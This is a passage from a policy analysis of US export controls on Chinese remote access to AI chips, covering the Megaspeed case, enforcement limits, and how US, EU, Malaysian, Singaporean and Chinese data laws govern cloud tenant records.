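Another method is to add up known deals. Noah Tan collected several for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026). He gives chip numbers for two leases, which together cover 17,300 chips, or about 4% of the implied total of 460,000. He also mentions that Alibaba and ByteDance train models in Southeast Asian data centres, but does not say how many chips they use.

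Whether a deal becomes public depends partly on who the customer is. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how Reuters journalists learned from Chinese procurement documents that Shenzhen University had used A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud. Private companies don't have to publish their tenders, so a count based on published tenders would miss the largest customers.

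Prices provide a rough check. The Chinese internet company Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips in Japan, or $80,000 per chip over the contract. At that price, 60,000 chips would cost $4.8 billion and 200,000 would cost $16 billion. But Rogelberg also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Chinese investment in American data-centre computing will reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. Either ByteDance and others rent far more than the Center thinks, or SemiAnalysis is counting something broader, such as the construction of new sites.

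Researchers can often get better estimates by mapping buildings. Published estimates of data centre capacity in China differed by a factor of 15 before *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) mapped more than 1,000 sites. But a map of buildings doesn't identify the tenants, and the biggest tenant in China publishes no annual accounts for American investors.

The American cloud companies that rent to ByteDance have the contracts and bills, and could probably replace the range of 10,000 to 200,000 with a fairly exact number in an afternoon. The uncertainty therefore has little to do with technical difficulty. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says its own estimate required too much guesswork and argues that the US government should be able to see cloud companies' operations, even if it doesn't obstruct them.

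Even an exact number would not show what the chips are for. Rogelberg notes that some may not be for Chinese AI labs, since ByteDance still owns 19.9% of TikTok's American business.

### Lawful rentals in Southeast Asia and Japan

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. Tan describes such arrangements as neither secret nor illicit.

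The table compares this lease with Tencent's and with the range for ByteDance. It assumes a TPP of 40,000 per chip, as in Nvidia's GB200 systems.

| Customer and location | Chips | Total TPP | Multiple of the November threshold | Licence needed under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 | 92 million | 8 | Yes, if the service continues |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 | 600 million | 50 | Yes, if the service continues |
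| ByteDance, United States (low) | 10,000 | 400 million | 33 | No |
| ByteDance, United States (central) | 60,000 | 2.4 billion | 200 | No |
| ByteDance, United States (high) | 200,000 | 8 billion | 667 | No |

INF Tech's cluster is the smallest in the table, and Tan considers it big enough to adapt leading models but orders of magnitude too small to train new ones. That seems right for the newest models, whose developers use much larger clusters. But at 40% efficiency, 2,300 of these chips could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations in ninety days, well above the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. A single lease by a little-known start-up can therefore matter to a government looking for large training runs.

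According to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. BIS gave existing services until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so it will soon have to decide what happens to contracts that were legal when signed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that remote access was "a feature of the last policy" rather than a loophole.

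### Why Washington waited, and the August 2026 review

Tan argued in May that BIS already had the power to restrict foreign data centres by attaching conditions to licences for the chips they bought, but had chosen not to use it. He saw reasons for this restraint. The United States can repeat its threat to cut off cloud access but can carry it out only once, and China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, as it did in 2025 after another extension of American export controls.

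He also pointed out that rentals can let American intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers are doing, especially in the United States, where a surveillance law lets the government collect foreigners' data from cloud companies. This is probably why Chinese companies prefer to rent elsewhere. Restrictions on foreign data centres could give the agencies a better view by pushing some of these companies into American ones, but could also push others towards smuggled or Chinese-made chips, which are harder to monitor.

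The policy began to change in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as well as the best American systems. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips illegally and of using others remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The official hadn't coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). A few days later, BIS's enforcement staff started a review.

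BIS enforcement staff began to compile two lists of countries. The first was of countries with black markets that send restricted chips to China, and compiling it was ordinary enforcement work. The second was of countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely, and compiling it was unusual because remote use was generally legal. Almost four years after BIS first restricted AI chips, its staff were still working out where the remote use took place.

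Stanciuc wrote that it was unclear whether BIS could regulate cloud deals at all. The November rule avoids much of that problem in roughly the way Tan had described. BIS published the rule about three months after Bloomberg reported the review. BIS hasn't published the lists, so outsiders can't compare them with independent researchers' estimates.

### Megaspeed

The biggest public investigation concerns Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company that calls itself a partner of Nvidia. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that the company operated as 7Road International until March 2023. Since November 2023 it has belonged to Swiftdata, another Singapore company. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed's affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, making it the largest buyer in Southeast Asia.

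Buying that much hardware isn't illegal. The legal questions are whether anyone sent the chips on to China without a licence and whether Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese. If it was, BIS's 2023 headquarters rule could have applied even if the chips stayed in Malaysia.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that in May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That month BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials made an on-site check and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

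American officials had also noticed that Megaspeed was importing more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware. Comparing imports with data-centre capacity is a useful test because large clusters need so much electricity, and a large power connection is harder to fake than a customer list. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $4.6 billion would buy 115,000 chips. Those chips would need about 144 megawatts before cooling if each eight-chip server draws 10 kilowatts. But a mismatch doesn't prove that chips went to China, because some could be in storage or in undisclosed data centres.

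The allegations became public in October 2025, when The New York Times reported on about $2 billion of chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia replied that its checks had found no sign of diversion, and that Megaspeed's owner was based outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list four months earlier. A supplier can stop sales as a precaution without having found diversion, but Nvidia's public reply was more reassuring than its decision to stop selling to Megaspeed.

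In a letter to the commerce secretary, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) treated the allegations as established. He called Megaspeed "yet another case of diversion" and described it as a spin-off of a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, was more careful. In its report on chip smuggling, *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) wrote that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

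BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. BIS didn't say that any diversion had occurred, and it didn't identify any chips or sites. One of the seven is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had a financial arrangement with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

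Megaspeed says it conducted "lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The company has hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance. Bot Mutiny found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed as of 24 November. Investigators have not publicly proved that chips reached China, that a Chinese company controlled Megaspeed, or that its customers' remote use broke the law. The size of the case is also uncertain. Rogelberg values the chips under suspicion at $7.5 billion or more, while Bloomberg counted $4.6 billion in imports.

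Officials and journalists relied on import records, data-centre capacity, ownership and financing, and none of the public evidence comes from access logs. An ownership check that stopped at the company's immediate parent would have found only another Singapore company. Straits Times reporters learned more by visiting the parent's address, where they found an interior design firm. A provider could make the same visit without collecting anything about individual users.

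### What inspectors and prosecutors can do

BIS took 17 months after inspecting Megaspeed to blacklist it, even though the company was the region's biggest buyer and investigators had Nvidia's sales records. BIS would struggle to give hundreds of smaller data centres that much attention. Tan cites Government Accountability Office findings that BIS is already overstretched by hardware controls alone, and expects cloud providers to do most of the customer checks.

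Inspectors can count chips and compare serial numbers with sales records, but this confirms only which chips are present on the day of the visit. Tom's Hardware describes smuggling schemes in which companies removed chips from servers after an inspection. Even if every chip is in place, inspectors still need ownership and allocation records to learn about remote use.

According to the departments' joint statement, prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. Those cases are about moving hardware, so they provide almost no evidence of how well BIS can detect unlicensed renting, which it has only just begun to regulate.

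Trade records also show only a small part of the smuggling. Kondi found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. She also found that Chinese universities and research institutes paid $1.7 million for 56 restricted chips, about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would be roughly 440 chips, compared with Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents. Kondi says her figures almost certainly understate the problem. Remote use is even harder to find in customs data because nothing has to cross a border when a customer changes.

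### Nvidia's influence over its customers

Nvidia may have more day-to-day influence than BIS over foreign data centres, because their operators want its next generation of chips. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had asked the server makers Dell and Super Micro to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they bought. In November 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the company was imposing a 51% non-Chinese quota on cloud partners abroad.

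Meeting the quota would not be enough to comply with BIS's rule. If the quota means that non-Chinese customers must rent at least 51% of the chips, a data centre with 4,000 H200s could still rent 1,960 to Chinese companies. Those chips would total about 31 million TPP, more than twice the amount that triggers a licence requirement. The quota's reliability also depends on how well the data centre checks its tenants and their owners.

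Nvidia also has mixed incentives, because it can lose future sales if Washington decides that its customers are evading the rules, but it earns money from every data centre that buys its chips to serve Chinese customers. BIS can put pressure on the buyers through the Entity List. It will refuse licences to supply Megaspeed by default, and Liang notes that even spare parts may become hard to get.

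This pressure works best while data centres have no good alternative to American chips. Tan says that Chinese manufacturers currently have few AI chips to spare for export, but warns that heavy compliance demands could eventually lead foreign data centres to prefer Chinese hardware. BIS's threat to penalise countries that tolerate evasion has the same weakness. It is serious for a government that wants to host American cloud companies, but carrying it out would also hurt those companies and give the country a reason to buy from China.

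### What Southeast Asian governments have done

Singapore has investigated chip sales under its own law. In February 2025, police and customs officials raided more than 20 locations, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud in a case that news outlets linked to Nvidia chips bound for China (Lim 2025, *Singapore charges three with fraud in cases reportedly linked to smuggling*). K. Shanmugam, then minister for law and home affairs, said that Singapore had acted on an anonymous tip rather than a foreign government's request, and that the case was not directly tied to American export controls.

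A buyer who lies to a server supplier about where the equipment will go may commit fraud in Singapore, whatever American law requires. But a cloud company that openly rents a Chinese customer remote access to chips deceives nobody, so Singaporean prosecutors might have no case even if BIS thought the company needed a licence.

Singapore has offered the United States more direct help since the Megaspeed case became prominent. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reported Prime Minister Lawrence Wong saying that Singapore could help American officials check how companies use AI chips there. A week later, CNA's *Nvidia chip investigations* (2026) reported that the two governments were working on a mechanism to help the United States enforce its chip controls. Singapore is also investigating whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law, partly by checking documents and end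 users, according to *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong Pei Ting, 2026).

Singapore's prime minister said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore are sent on to other countries (CNA, *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*, 2026). Singaporean officials may therefore be able to examine a buyer's contracts and bank accounts but not its servers.

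Malaysia, where some of those servers are, has concentrated on stopping chips from leaving the country. In July 2025 its trade ministry began requiring a permit to export or transship American AI chips. The permit requirement could help against smuggling but not against remote use, because a chip rented remotely stays where it is. In the hypothetical case of the 1,000 H200s, Malaysian officials could inspect the chips and Singaporean officials could question the tenant, but they would have to combine their evidence to find the developer.

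## Which country's law governs the records?

Several countries' laws can apply to the same record. One may apply because of where the chip's technology came from, another because of where a company stores the record, and another because of who controls it. A provider that obeys an American request can therefore break a European or Malaysian law. The risk is greatest for logs of named employees. Information about who owns a company is much easier to share across borders.

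Suppose the Singapore company in the hypothetical case belongs to a developer in Shenzhen. The company leases its 1,000 H200s from a Malaysian operator owned by a German cloud group. The group's security team in Frankfurt runs the login system for all its data centres. BIS asks the Malaysian operator for the tenant's ownership file and ninety days of login records.

### How American law reaches a data centre in Malaysia

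BIS bases its authority on the chips. Its regulations cover American-made goods wherever they are. Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, they also cover goods that foreign factories make directly from certain American technology or software, or in plants that are products of that technology or software. An H200 made in Taiwan and installed in Malaysia can therefore come under American law even if it has never been in the United States. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of these rules for AI chips when it rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule.

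Once American law covers the chips, BIS can impose duties on the company that has them. According to BIS's *Producing and inspecting records*, when an official asks, companies abroad must hand over, free of charge, any record that the export regulations require them to keep. This probably includes the file on the tenant's ownership, since BIS requires due diligence on ownership, but it may not include the login records, because BIS hasn't clearly required anyone to keep them.

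If the Malaysian operator refuses, BIS has few legal ways to force it. The regulations let BIS subpoena people in the United States and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena, but they include no such power over people abroad. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section on export controls allows BIS to investigate outside the country only in ways "consistent with applicable law". BIS's main leverage is still its control over the supply of new chips.

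The pending Remote Access Security Act could make login records more important. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that negligence about whether a foreign person was using an item remotely would meet the bill's standard of fault. If the bill passed, BIS could write rules that depend on where users are, and a provider that kept no record of their locations might look negligent.

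### If an American company ran the data centre

An American provider would face another law, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which limits how the government gets customer records. The Act's chapter of the U.S. Code, *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, bars a company that offers computing services to the public from voluntarily giving a customer's records to a government body, with exceptions that include the customer's consent. So a provider that noticed forty accounts logging in from Hangzhou couldn't email the log to BIS unless an exception applied. It could avoid the problem by writing consent into the lease. The Act counts only American authorities as government bodies, so the provider could send the same log to Malaysia's trade ministry without consent.

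If BIS demands the records, what it can get depends on the kind of demand. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* section lets an agency use an administrative subpoena to get:

- the customer's name and address
- the times and durations of sessions
- the length and type of service
- account identifiers and temporarily assigned network addresses
- the means and source of payment.

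An agency can issue this kind of subpoena without a judge's approval and without notifying the customer, although the Constitution limits how broad the subpoena can be. To get other customer records, the agency generally needs a warrant, the customer's consent, or a court order backed by specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation.

The list includes login times and network addresses but not shareholders or parent companies. A subpoena alone could get BIS the records least useful for enforcing the November rule, but not the ones it most needs. If BIS were only checking whether a provider needed a licence, it might have no criminal investigation to support a court order. It could still ask the tenant directly or make disclosure a condition of a licence.

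Some providers may fall outside the Act. An on-demand cloud is open to the public, but a company that negotiates a single lease of a whole cluster is less clearly offering a service "to the public". A landlord that provides only space and power is probably not offering a computing service.

Moving the records abroad doesn't protect them from US investigators. In its 2017 *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the Department of Justice asked the Supreme Court whether Microsoft had to hand over emails it had stored in Ireland. Congress answered the question before the Court did, by passing the CLOUD Act in March 2018. Under the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* section, a provider must disclose records in its "possession, custody, or control" even if they are outside the United States. An American cloud company's logs in Malaysia are therefore as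 accessible to investigators as its logs in Virginia.

Congress also gave providers a way to object when an American demand would make them break foreign law, but it helps little here. The provider must object within fourteen days, and the foreign country must have a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, as Britain does. The procedure covers only the contents of communications, not login or ownership records. For those records, a provider would have to rely on older case law that allows judges to weigh the interests of both countries.

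The CLOUD Act can also apply to foreign-owned companies. The German group could come under it if it did enough business in the United States for American courts to have jurisdiction over it. If those courts had jurisdiction only over its American subsidiary, the Act's application to the Frankfurt team's records would depend on whether the subsidiary controlled them.

### When a login record is personal data

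The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies to the Frankfurt team because the team handles the records as part of its work in the EU, even though the tenant and machines are in Asia. German ownership alone wouldn't bring the Malaysian operator under the GDPR. If staff in Kuala Lumpur ran the login system themselves, the GDPR would probably not apply to their logs. The group could therefore change which privacy law applies by reorganising its IT department.

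The GDPR protects information about identifiable living people. A log that names an engineer is clearly personal data, but one with only a staff number and a network address is harder to classify. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice are important here.

Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sued the German government for keeping the network addresses of people who visited its websites. The government couldn't tell from an address who the visitor was, but the visitor's internet company could. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that the addresses were personal data if the government had a legal way to get the visitor's name, for instance through the authorities after a cyber-attack. They wouldn't have been personal data if identifying someone had been illegal or had taken a disproportionate effort.

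In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing European banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. The Court held that coded data are personal data for a recipient only if that recipient could reasonably identify the people. But the board itself could identify them, so it should have told them that Deloitte might receive their comments.

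The Frankfurt team could argue that the tenant's staff numbers are anonymous because only the tenant can match them to names. That argument is weaker if the lease gives the provider a right to demand the names, and weaker still if the log shows one person's movements over three months. It would be hard to defend once the team sent the log to BIS, which could use its powers to get the names from the tenant. The Court has accepted that data can become personal when a company gives them to someone who has the means to identify the people.

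In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR. The change would make little difference to this request, since BIS would be asking for the log in order to find out who was using the chips.

### Why an American rule is not a legal obligation in Europe

Under Article 6 of the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal grounds to handle personal data. One is the need to comply with a legal obligation, but the obligation must come from EU or member state law, so BIS's November rule doesn't count. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, confirmed in its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) that a foreign authority's request isn't in itself a legal ground for handing over data.

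The board considers most of the other grounds unpromising. It thinks consent will usually be inappropriate when an authority is using its official powers. An engineer whose employer asks for consent may also not feel free to refuse. The board rules out relying on a contract with the person. It accepts that protecting someone's vital interests could justify disclosure in rare cases, such as the abduction of a child. A public-interest task would need a basis in European or national law.

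That leaves "legitimate interests", which requires a company to show that it needs the data and that its reasons outweigh the rights of the people concerned. The EDPB accepts this ground for disclosures to foreign authorities only in exceptional circumstances. It also says a company can't use this ground to stockpile data in case the police ask for them, if the collection is unrelated to its own business.

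The Frankfurt team needs ordinary access logs to detect intruders. That might justify keeping them for several months, but not for five years just because BIS could ask for them. Checking a tenant's owners is easier to defend. The group needs American licences to buy chips, so it has a commercial reason to find out whether a tenant is Chinese-owned, and it can do that without recording each engineer's working hours.

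Article 48 of the GDPR also complicates sending the logs to BIS. Under it, a foreign order to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The European Data Protection Board interprets the article as covering any official request, even one the company could refuse without penalty. It also includes any way of making the data accessible, so letting a BIS official read the log on a screen in Frankfurt would be covered.

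Without such an agreement, the team would need a legal ground under Article 6 and a separate one for sending the data abroad. The EU has approved transfers to American companies that join its Data Privacy Framework, but BIS is not one of them. Article 49 contains exceptions for important public interests and legal claims, but the board says these are mainly for occasional transfers. A single request about a tenant under investigation might qualify, but a monthly delivery of login records almost certainly wouldn't.

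The board says that if a legal assistance treaty covers the case, the company should generally refer the foreign authority to the national authorities in the company's own country. That could work for an American criminal investigation into forged ownership papers, but a routine check on whether a data centre needs a licence may fall outside the treaty.

BIS could instead ask the German group's American subsidiary, which would then ask its parent in Frankfurt. The board treats a request from an American parent to its European subsidiary as outside Article 48, and the same reasoning should apply in reverse. The Frankfurt parent would still need a legal ground to send the log, although the Data Privacy Framework might help if the American subsidiary had joined it.

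The GDPR can also make it hard to keep an investigation secret. If the group handles staff accounts on the tenant's behalf, it must tell the tenant about BIS's request without undue delay and should follow the tenant's instructions. Only EU or member-state law can forbid it to tell the tenant, on important public-interest grounds. An American secrecy order wouldn't be enough, so the group might have to warn the tenant that BIS was investigating. Fines for unlawful transfers can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

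### Records about companies

Privacy laws in the EU, Malaysia and Singapore protect people rather than companies, so they generally do not cover the tenant's name, its ultimate parent's headquarters or the number of chips it rents. They do cover directors' names, home addresses and passport copies, which an ownership file may also contain. The Stored Communications Act does not distinguish between people and companies, and it protects some company records more strongly than it protects login times.

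| Record | Privacy law in the EU, Malaysia and Singapore | What a US agency needs to demand it under the Stored Communications Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimate parent's name and headquarters | Outside | Court order, warrant or consent |
| Names of directors and individual owners | Inside, though Singapore exempts business contact details | Court order, warrant or consent |
| Number of chips and rental dates | Outside | Subpoena for the length and type of service, otherwise as above |
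| Named engineers' login times and network addresses | Inside | Subpoena for times and addresses |

The German group could send BIS a short statement giving the ultimate parent's name and headquarters, and the total processing performance of the leased chips. That would show whether the tenant alone exceeds the November threshold without disclosing personal data. The group would still have to check what it had promised the tenant about confidentiality.

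EU law also gives some protection to records about companies. Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, covers non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU. Providers must take measures to stop foreign governments from getting the data in ways that would conflict with EU or national law, including laws on trade secrets. Where no international agreement applies, a provider may comply with a foreign demand only if the foreign legal system requires demands to be specific and give reasons, lets a court review the provider's objections, and allows that court to take European legal interests into account. The provider must then hand over as little as possible, and must normally tell the customer first unless secrecy is necessary for law enforcement.

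A BIS request about one named tenant might be specific enough, but a request for every customer in Southeast Asia probably wouldn't be. Court review would be a problem in either case. A provider in the United States can argue its case before a federal judge if BIS tries to enforce a subpoena, but a request to a company abroad involves no subpoena. The U.S. Code also exempts most of BIS's export-control work from the law companies usually use to challenge federal agencies in court.

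The Data Act would not apply if the Malaysian operator kept the ownership file only in Malaysia. It is also unclear whether a long lease of particular machines is a "data processing service" under the Act, since the definition describes on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources.

### Malaysian and Singaporean law

Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act covers personal data in commercial transactions, which should include the logs if the operator keeps a copy. The Act allows a company to process data without consent to comply with a legal obligation but, unlike the GDPR, doesn't specify which country's law must impose the obligation. The operator could argue that American export rules qualify, but a Malaysian court might disagree.

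The operator would also need a legal basis for sending the logs abroad. Since 2025 the Act has allowed transfers to countries whose laws are similar to Malaysia's or give equivalent protection. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the operator might have to rely on consent or another exception.

AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that operators should follow the new American restrictions. His statement doesn't change the privacy law, but it makes Malaysian officials less likely to punish an operator for complying.

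The tenant in Singapore has its own list of which engineer uses which account. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act exempts business contact details, such as an employee's name, job title and work email address, but not the employee's login times. To disclose those times, a company generally needs consent, a specific exception or a requirement in Singaporean law, and BIS's request is not a requirement in Singaporean law. If Singapore's police demanded the same records under their own powers, the tenant would have a clear legal duty to comply.

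### China's restrictions

The tenant's parent in Shenzhen may have the evidence most useful to BIS, such as the contract for the model and the personnel file that matches staff numbers to names. Under Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, organisations and people in China need official approval to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law contains a similar rule for personal information. The Chinese government is unlikely to approve a request that would help BIS restrict a Chinese company.

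These rules don't seem to prevent the Malaysian operator from handing over its own logs, since it stores them in Malaysia or Germany. They do make it harder to check what the tenant says. A parent company that refuses to send its shareholder register might be hiding something, or its lawyers might think the register would end up with BIS. The provider can sometimes use public company registers and stock-exchange filings instead.

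A greater risk for the German group is China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021. Article 12 forbids organisations and individuals from carrying out, or helping to carry out, foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens and companies. A Chinese company harmed by such a violation can sue for damages in a Chinese court. In May 2025, China's commerce ministry warned that anyone who helped to enforce American restrictions on Huawei's AI chips might be violating this law.

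If the German group cancelled the lease because BIS refused a licence, the parent in Shenzhen could argue that the group had carried out a discriminatory American measure. It might make the same argument if the group handed over the ownership file. A Chinese judgment would matter little to a company with no business in China, but a European group with customers or factories there could lose far more than the lease was worth. It would have to choose between that risk and losing its supply of American chips.

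### Local laws and local records

A provider would face less conflict if its own country required it to identify customers. A European law requiring this would create a legal obligation that the GDPR recognises, as European anti-money-laundering laws already do for banks. Providers would still need a separate legal basis for sending the information abroad, and the law could limit such transfers to particular records and authorities.

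Malaysia is considering a law that would let its government monitor data centres and their use of powerful chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Anyone planning to build a data centre would have to disclose the operator, the location and the number of GPUs being brought in. Malaysian officials would then know where the chips are, but the law as described would not require disclosure of the tenants, so BIS would still need the operator's customer records.

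In the same report, Johari gave his reason for not investigating Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. If the company bought GPUs for its own data centres, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". Malaysia's export permits don't apply to renting.

A separate data-centre bill may not fill the gap. Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026) says the economy ministry expects to present it to the cabinet in 2027. The bill's stated aims are to address energy and water concerns and ensure that investments benefit Malaysia's digital economy. The government could add rules on tenants, but it may hesitate to burden an industry that has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021.

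A country could also keep the records at home and send only the conclusions abroad. A Malaysian official could examine the ownership file and tell BIS whether the ultimate parent was Chinese and whether the tenant's chips exceeded 12 million TPP. No names or login times would leave Malaysia. BIS would have to trust the official, and the official would need legal power to see the file. If an American cloud company controls the records, this method gives less protection against the US government, because the CLOUD Act still covers them.

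### The SWIFT agreement

The EU and the United States have dealt with a similar conflict before. SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative whose network carries payment instructions between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began using administrative subpoenas to get records from SWIFT's data centre in Virginia, which held copies of messages from around the world, including those between European banks. SWIFT complied secretly until The New York Times revealed the programme in June 2006. Belgium's privacy regulator then found that SWIFT had broken Belgian law in how it complied with the subpoenas.

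SWIFT reorganised its network so that, from the end of 2009, it stored messages between European banks only in Europe. The Treasury then needed European cooperation to keep getting them. In February 2010 the European Parliament rejected a first agreement by 378 votes to 196, partly over privacy. In July it approved a revised version, which took effect on 1 August.

Under the agreement, the Treasury sends SWIFT a request and gives a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. The request must identify the data as clearly as possible, explain why the Treasury needs them and be as narrow as possible. Once Europol confirms that the request meets these conditions, it is legally binding in the EU as well as the United States, so SWIFT no longer has to break European law to comply.

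The agreement also limits what the Treasury can do with the data. Analysts may search for someone only if they already have evidence linking that person to terrorism or its financing, and they must record their reasons. They may not use data mining, in which software looks for suspicious patterns without a particular suspect. Independent overseers, including one appointed by the European Commission, can question and block searches. Within five years, the Treasury has to delete any data it hasn't extracted in a search. People can ask their national privacy regulator to check whether the Treasury has respected their rights.

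Critics doubted that Europol was a strict enough check. In November 2010 its data-protection supervisors inspected the first requests, all of which Europol had approved, and found them too general for Europol to verify properly. American officials had given some of the explanations orally, so the supervisors couldn't check those. Europol also receives intelligence from the programme, which gives it a reason to let the data transfers continue.

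Critics also objected that the Treasury received messages in bulk, because SWIFT couldn't pick out those of individual suspects. Most of the people in the data had no connection with terrorism. The Commission studied a European system that would have searched the messages in Europe and sent only the results to Washington, but decided in 2013 not to propose it. That October, after reports that the US National Security Agency had also been accessing SWIFT's network directly, the European Parliament voted 280 to 254 to call for suspending the agreement. The Commission said it had found no evidence of a breach and kept the agreement in force.

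An agreement on AI chips could avoid the bulk transfers, since a cloud provider can easily retrieve a single tenant's file. The agreement could make ownership and allocation records available on request and require stronger evidence before providers release login records. A court or privacy regulator with nothing to gain from the results could check the requests.

American rules on sharing information would be harder to reconcile with European law. According to the EDPB, an agreement covering personal data needs limits on passing the data on, rights that people can enforce, and independent supervision. Under the U.S. Code, officials who get information relevant to export enforcement must give it to other agencies with enforcement duties, and may share it case by case with agencies that have none. The law generally keeps such information from the public, but congressional committees can ask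 for it. The agreement would have to override some of these sharing rules, at least for engineers' names and logins.

An agreement would also have to cover many providers in several countries, while the SWIFT agreement covers one company. European governments shared the aim of finding terrorists and received leads in return. Apart from continued access to American chips, Malaysia has less to gain from identifying Chinese tenants whose leases are legal under Malaysian law. Even if Malaysia agreed to answer BIS's questions, it would need a law that let its officials get the answers from data centres.

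## What do civil-liberties critics object to?

Civil-liberties groups object most strongly to rules that would make cloud companies identify everyone who rents a server. They made most of their arguments in April 2024, in comments on BIS's proposal that American IaaS providers identify their foreign customers. Privacy groups appear to have said little specifically about AI chips. None of the big ones seems to have published a detailed response to the November 2026 rule or the Remote Access Security Act, though they could before BIS stops taking comments in January. The 2024 objections apply only partly to chips, because a person renting a $10-a-month server has more privacy to lose than a company leasing a cluster.

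### Identifying everyone to find the foreigners

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a Washington group that defends privacy online, supported BIS's aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but worried about how the checks would affect everyone else. The 2024 proposal exempted US citizens and permanent residents. A driving licence doesn't prove that someone is either, because foreign visitors can get one. The group therefore expected providers to ask for a passport, a green card or possibly a birth certificate, and to keep copies to show auditors they had checked. It thought this would be especially risky for journalists, dissidents and people who often travel abroad on business.

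The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade body for hosting and cloud companies, argued that BIS had defined IaaS so loosely that the checks might apply to someone starting a blog or storing family photos online. It said the government shouldn't make everyone "get a license to use the Internet".

BIS let providers choose their own verification methods and did not ask for passports. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted BIS to list acceptable evidence and require providers to destroy the documents promptly after checking them. Destroying the documents would reduce the risk from stored copies, but Americans would still have to identify themselves.

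The Consumer Choice Center, in *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024), argued that the checks were unnecessary because police can already get customer records with a warrant. But if a hacker opened an account with a false name and a stolen card, the provider has no true name to hand over when served with a warrant, which is why BIS wanted providers to verify identities.

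A provider could also have earned an exemption from the identity checks by running a good enough programme for detecting abuse. IST began a study of how such programmes might work, including one that several providers would share. They could look for suspicious behaviour instead of collecting everyone's name. The Consumer Choice Center warned that the exemption would have rewarded voluntary cooperation with law enforcement, giving providers a reason to hand over more than the law required. The Stored Communications Act bars most such disclosures, but its exception for protecting the provider's own property could cover some evidence about attacks.

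Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre can't identify the customers with Chinese parent companies without also questioning some that don't have one. But it asks companies who owns them, and most of its questions are about businesses rather than private individuals.

### Anonymous use of servers

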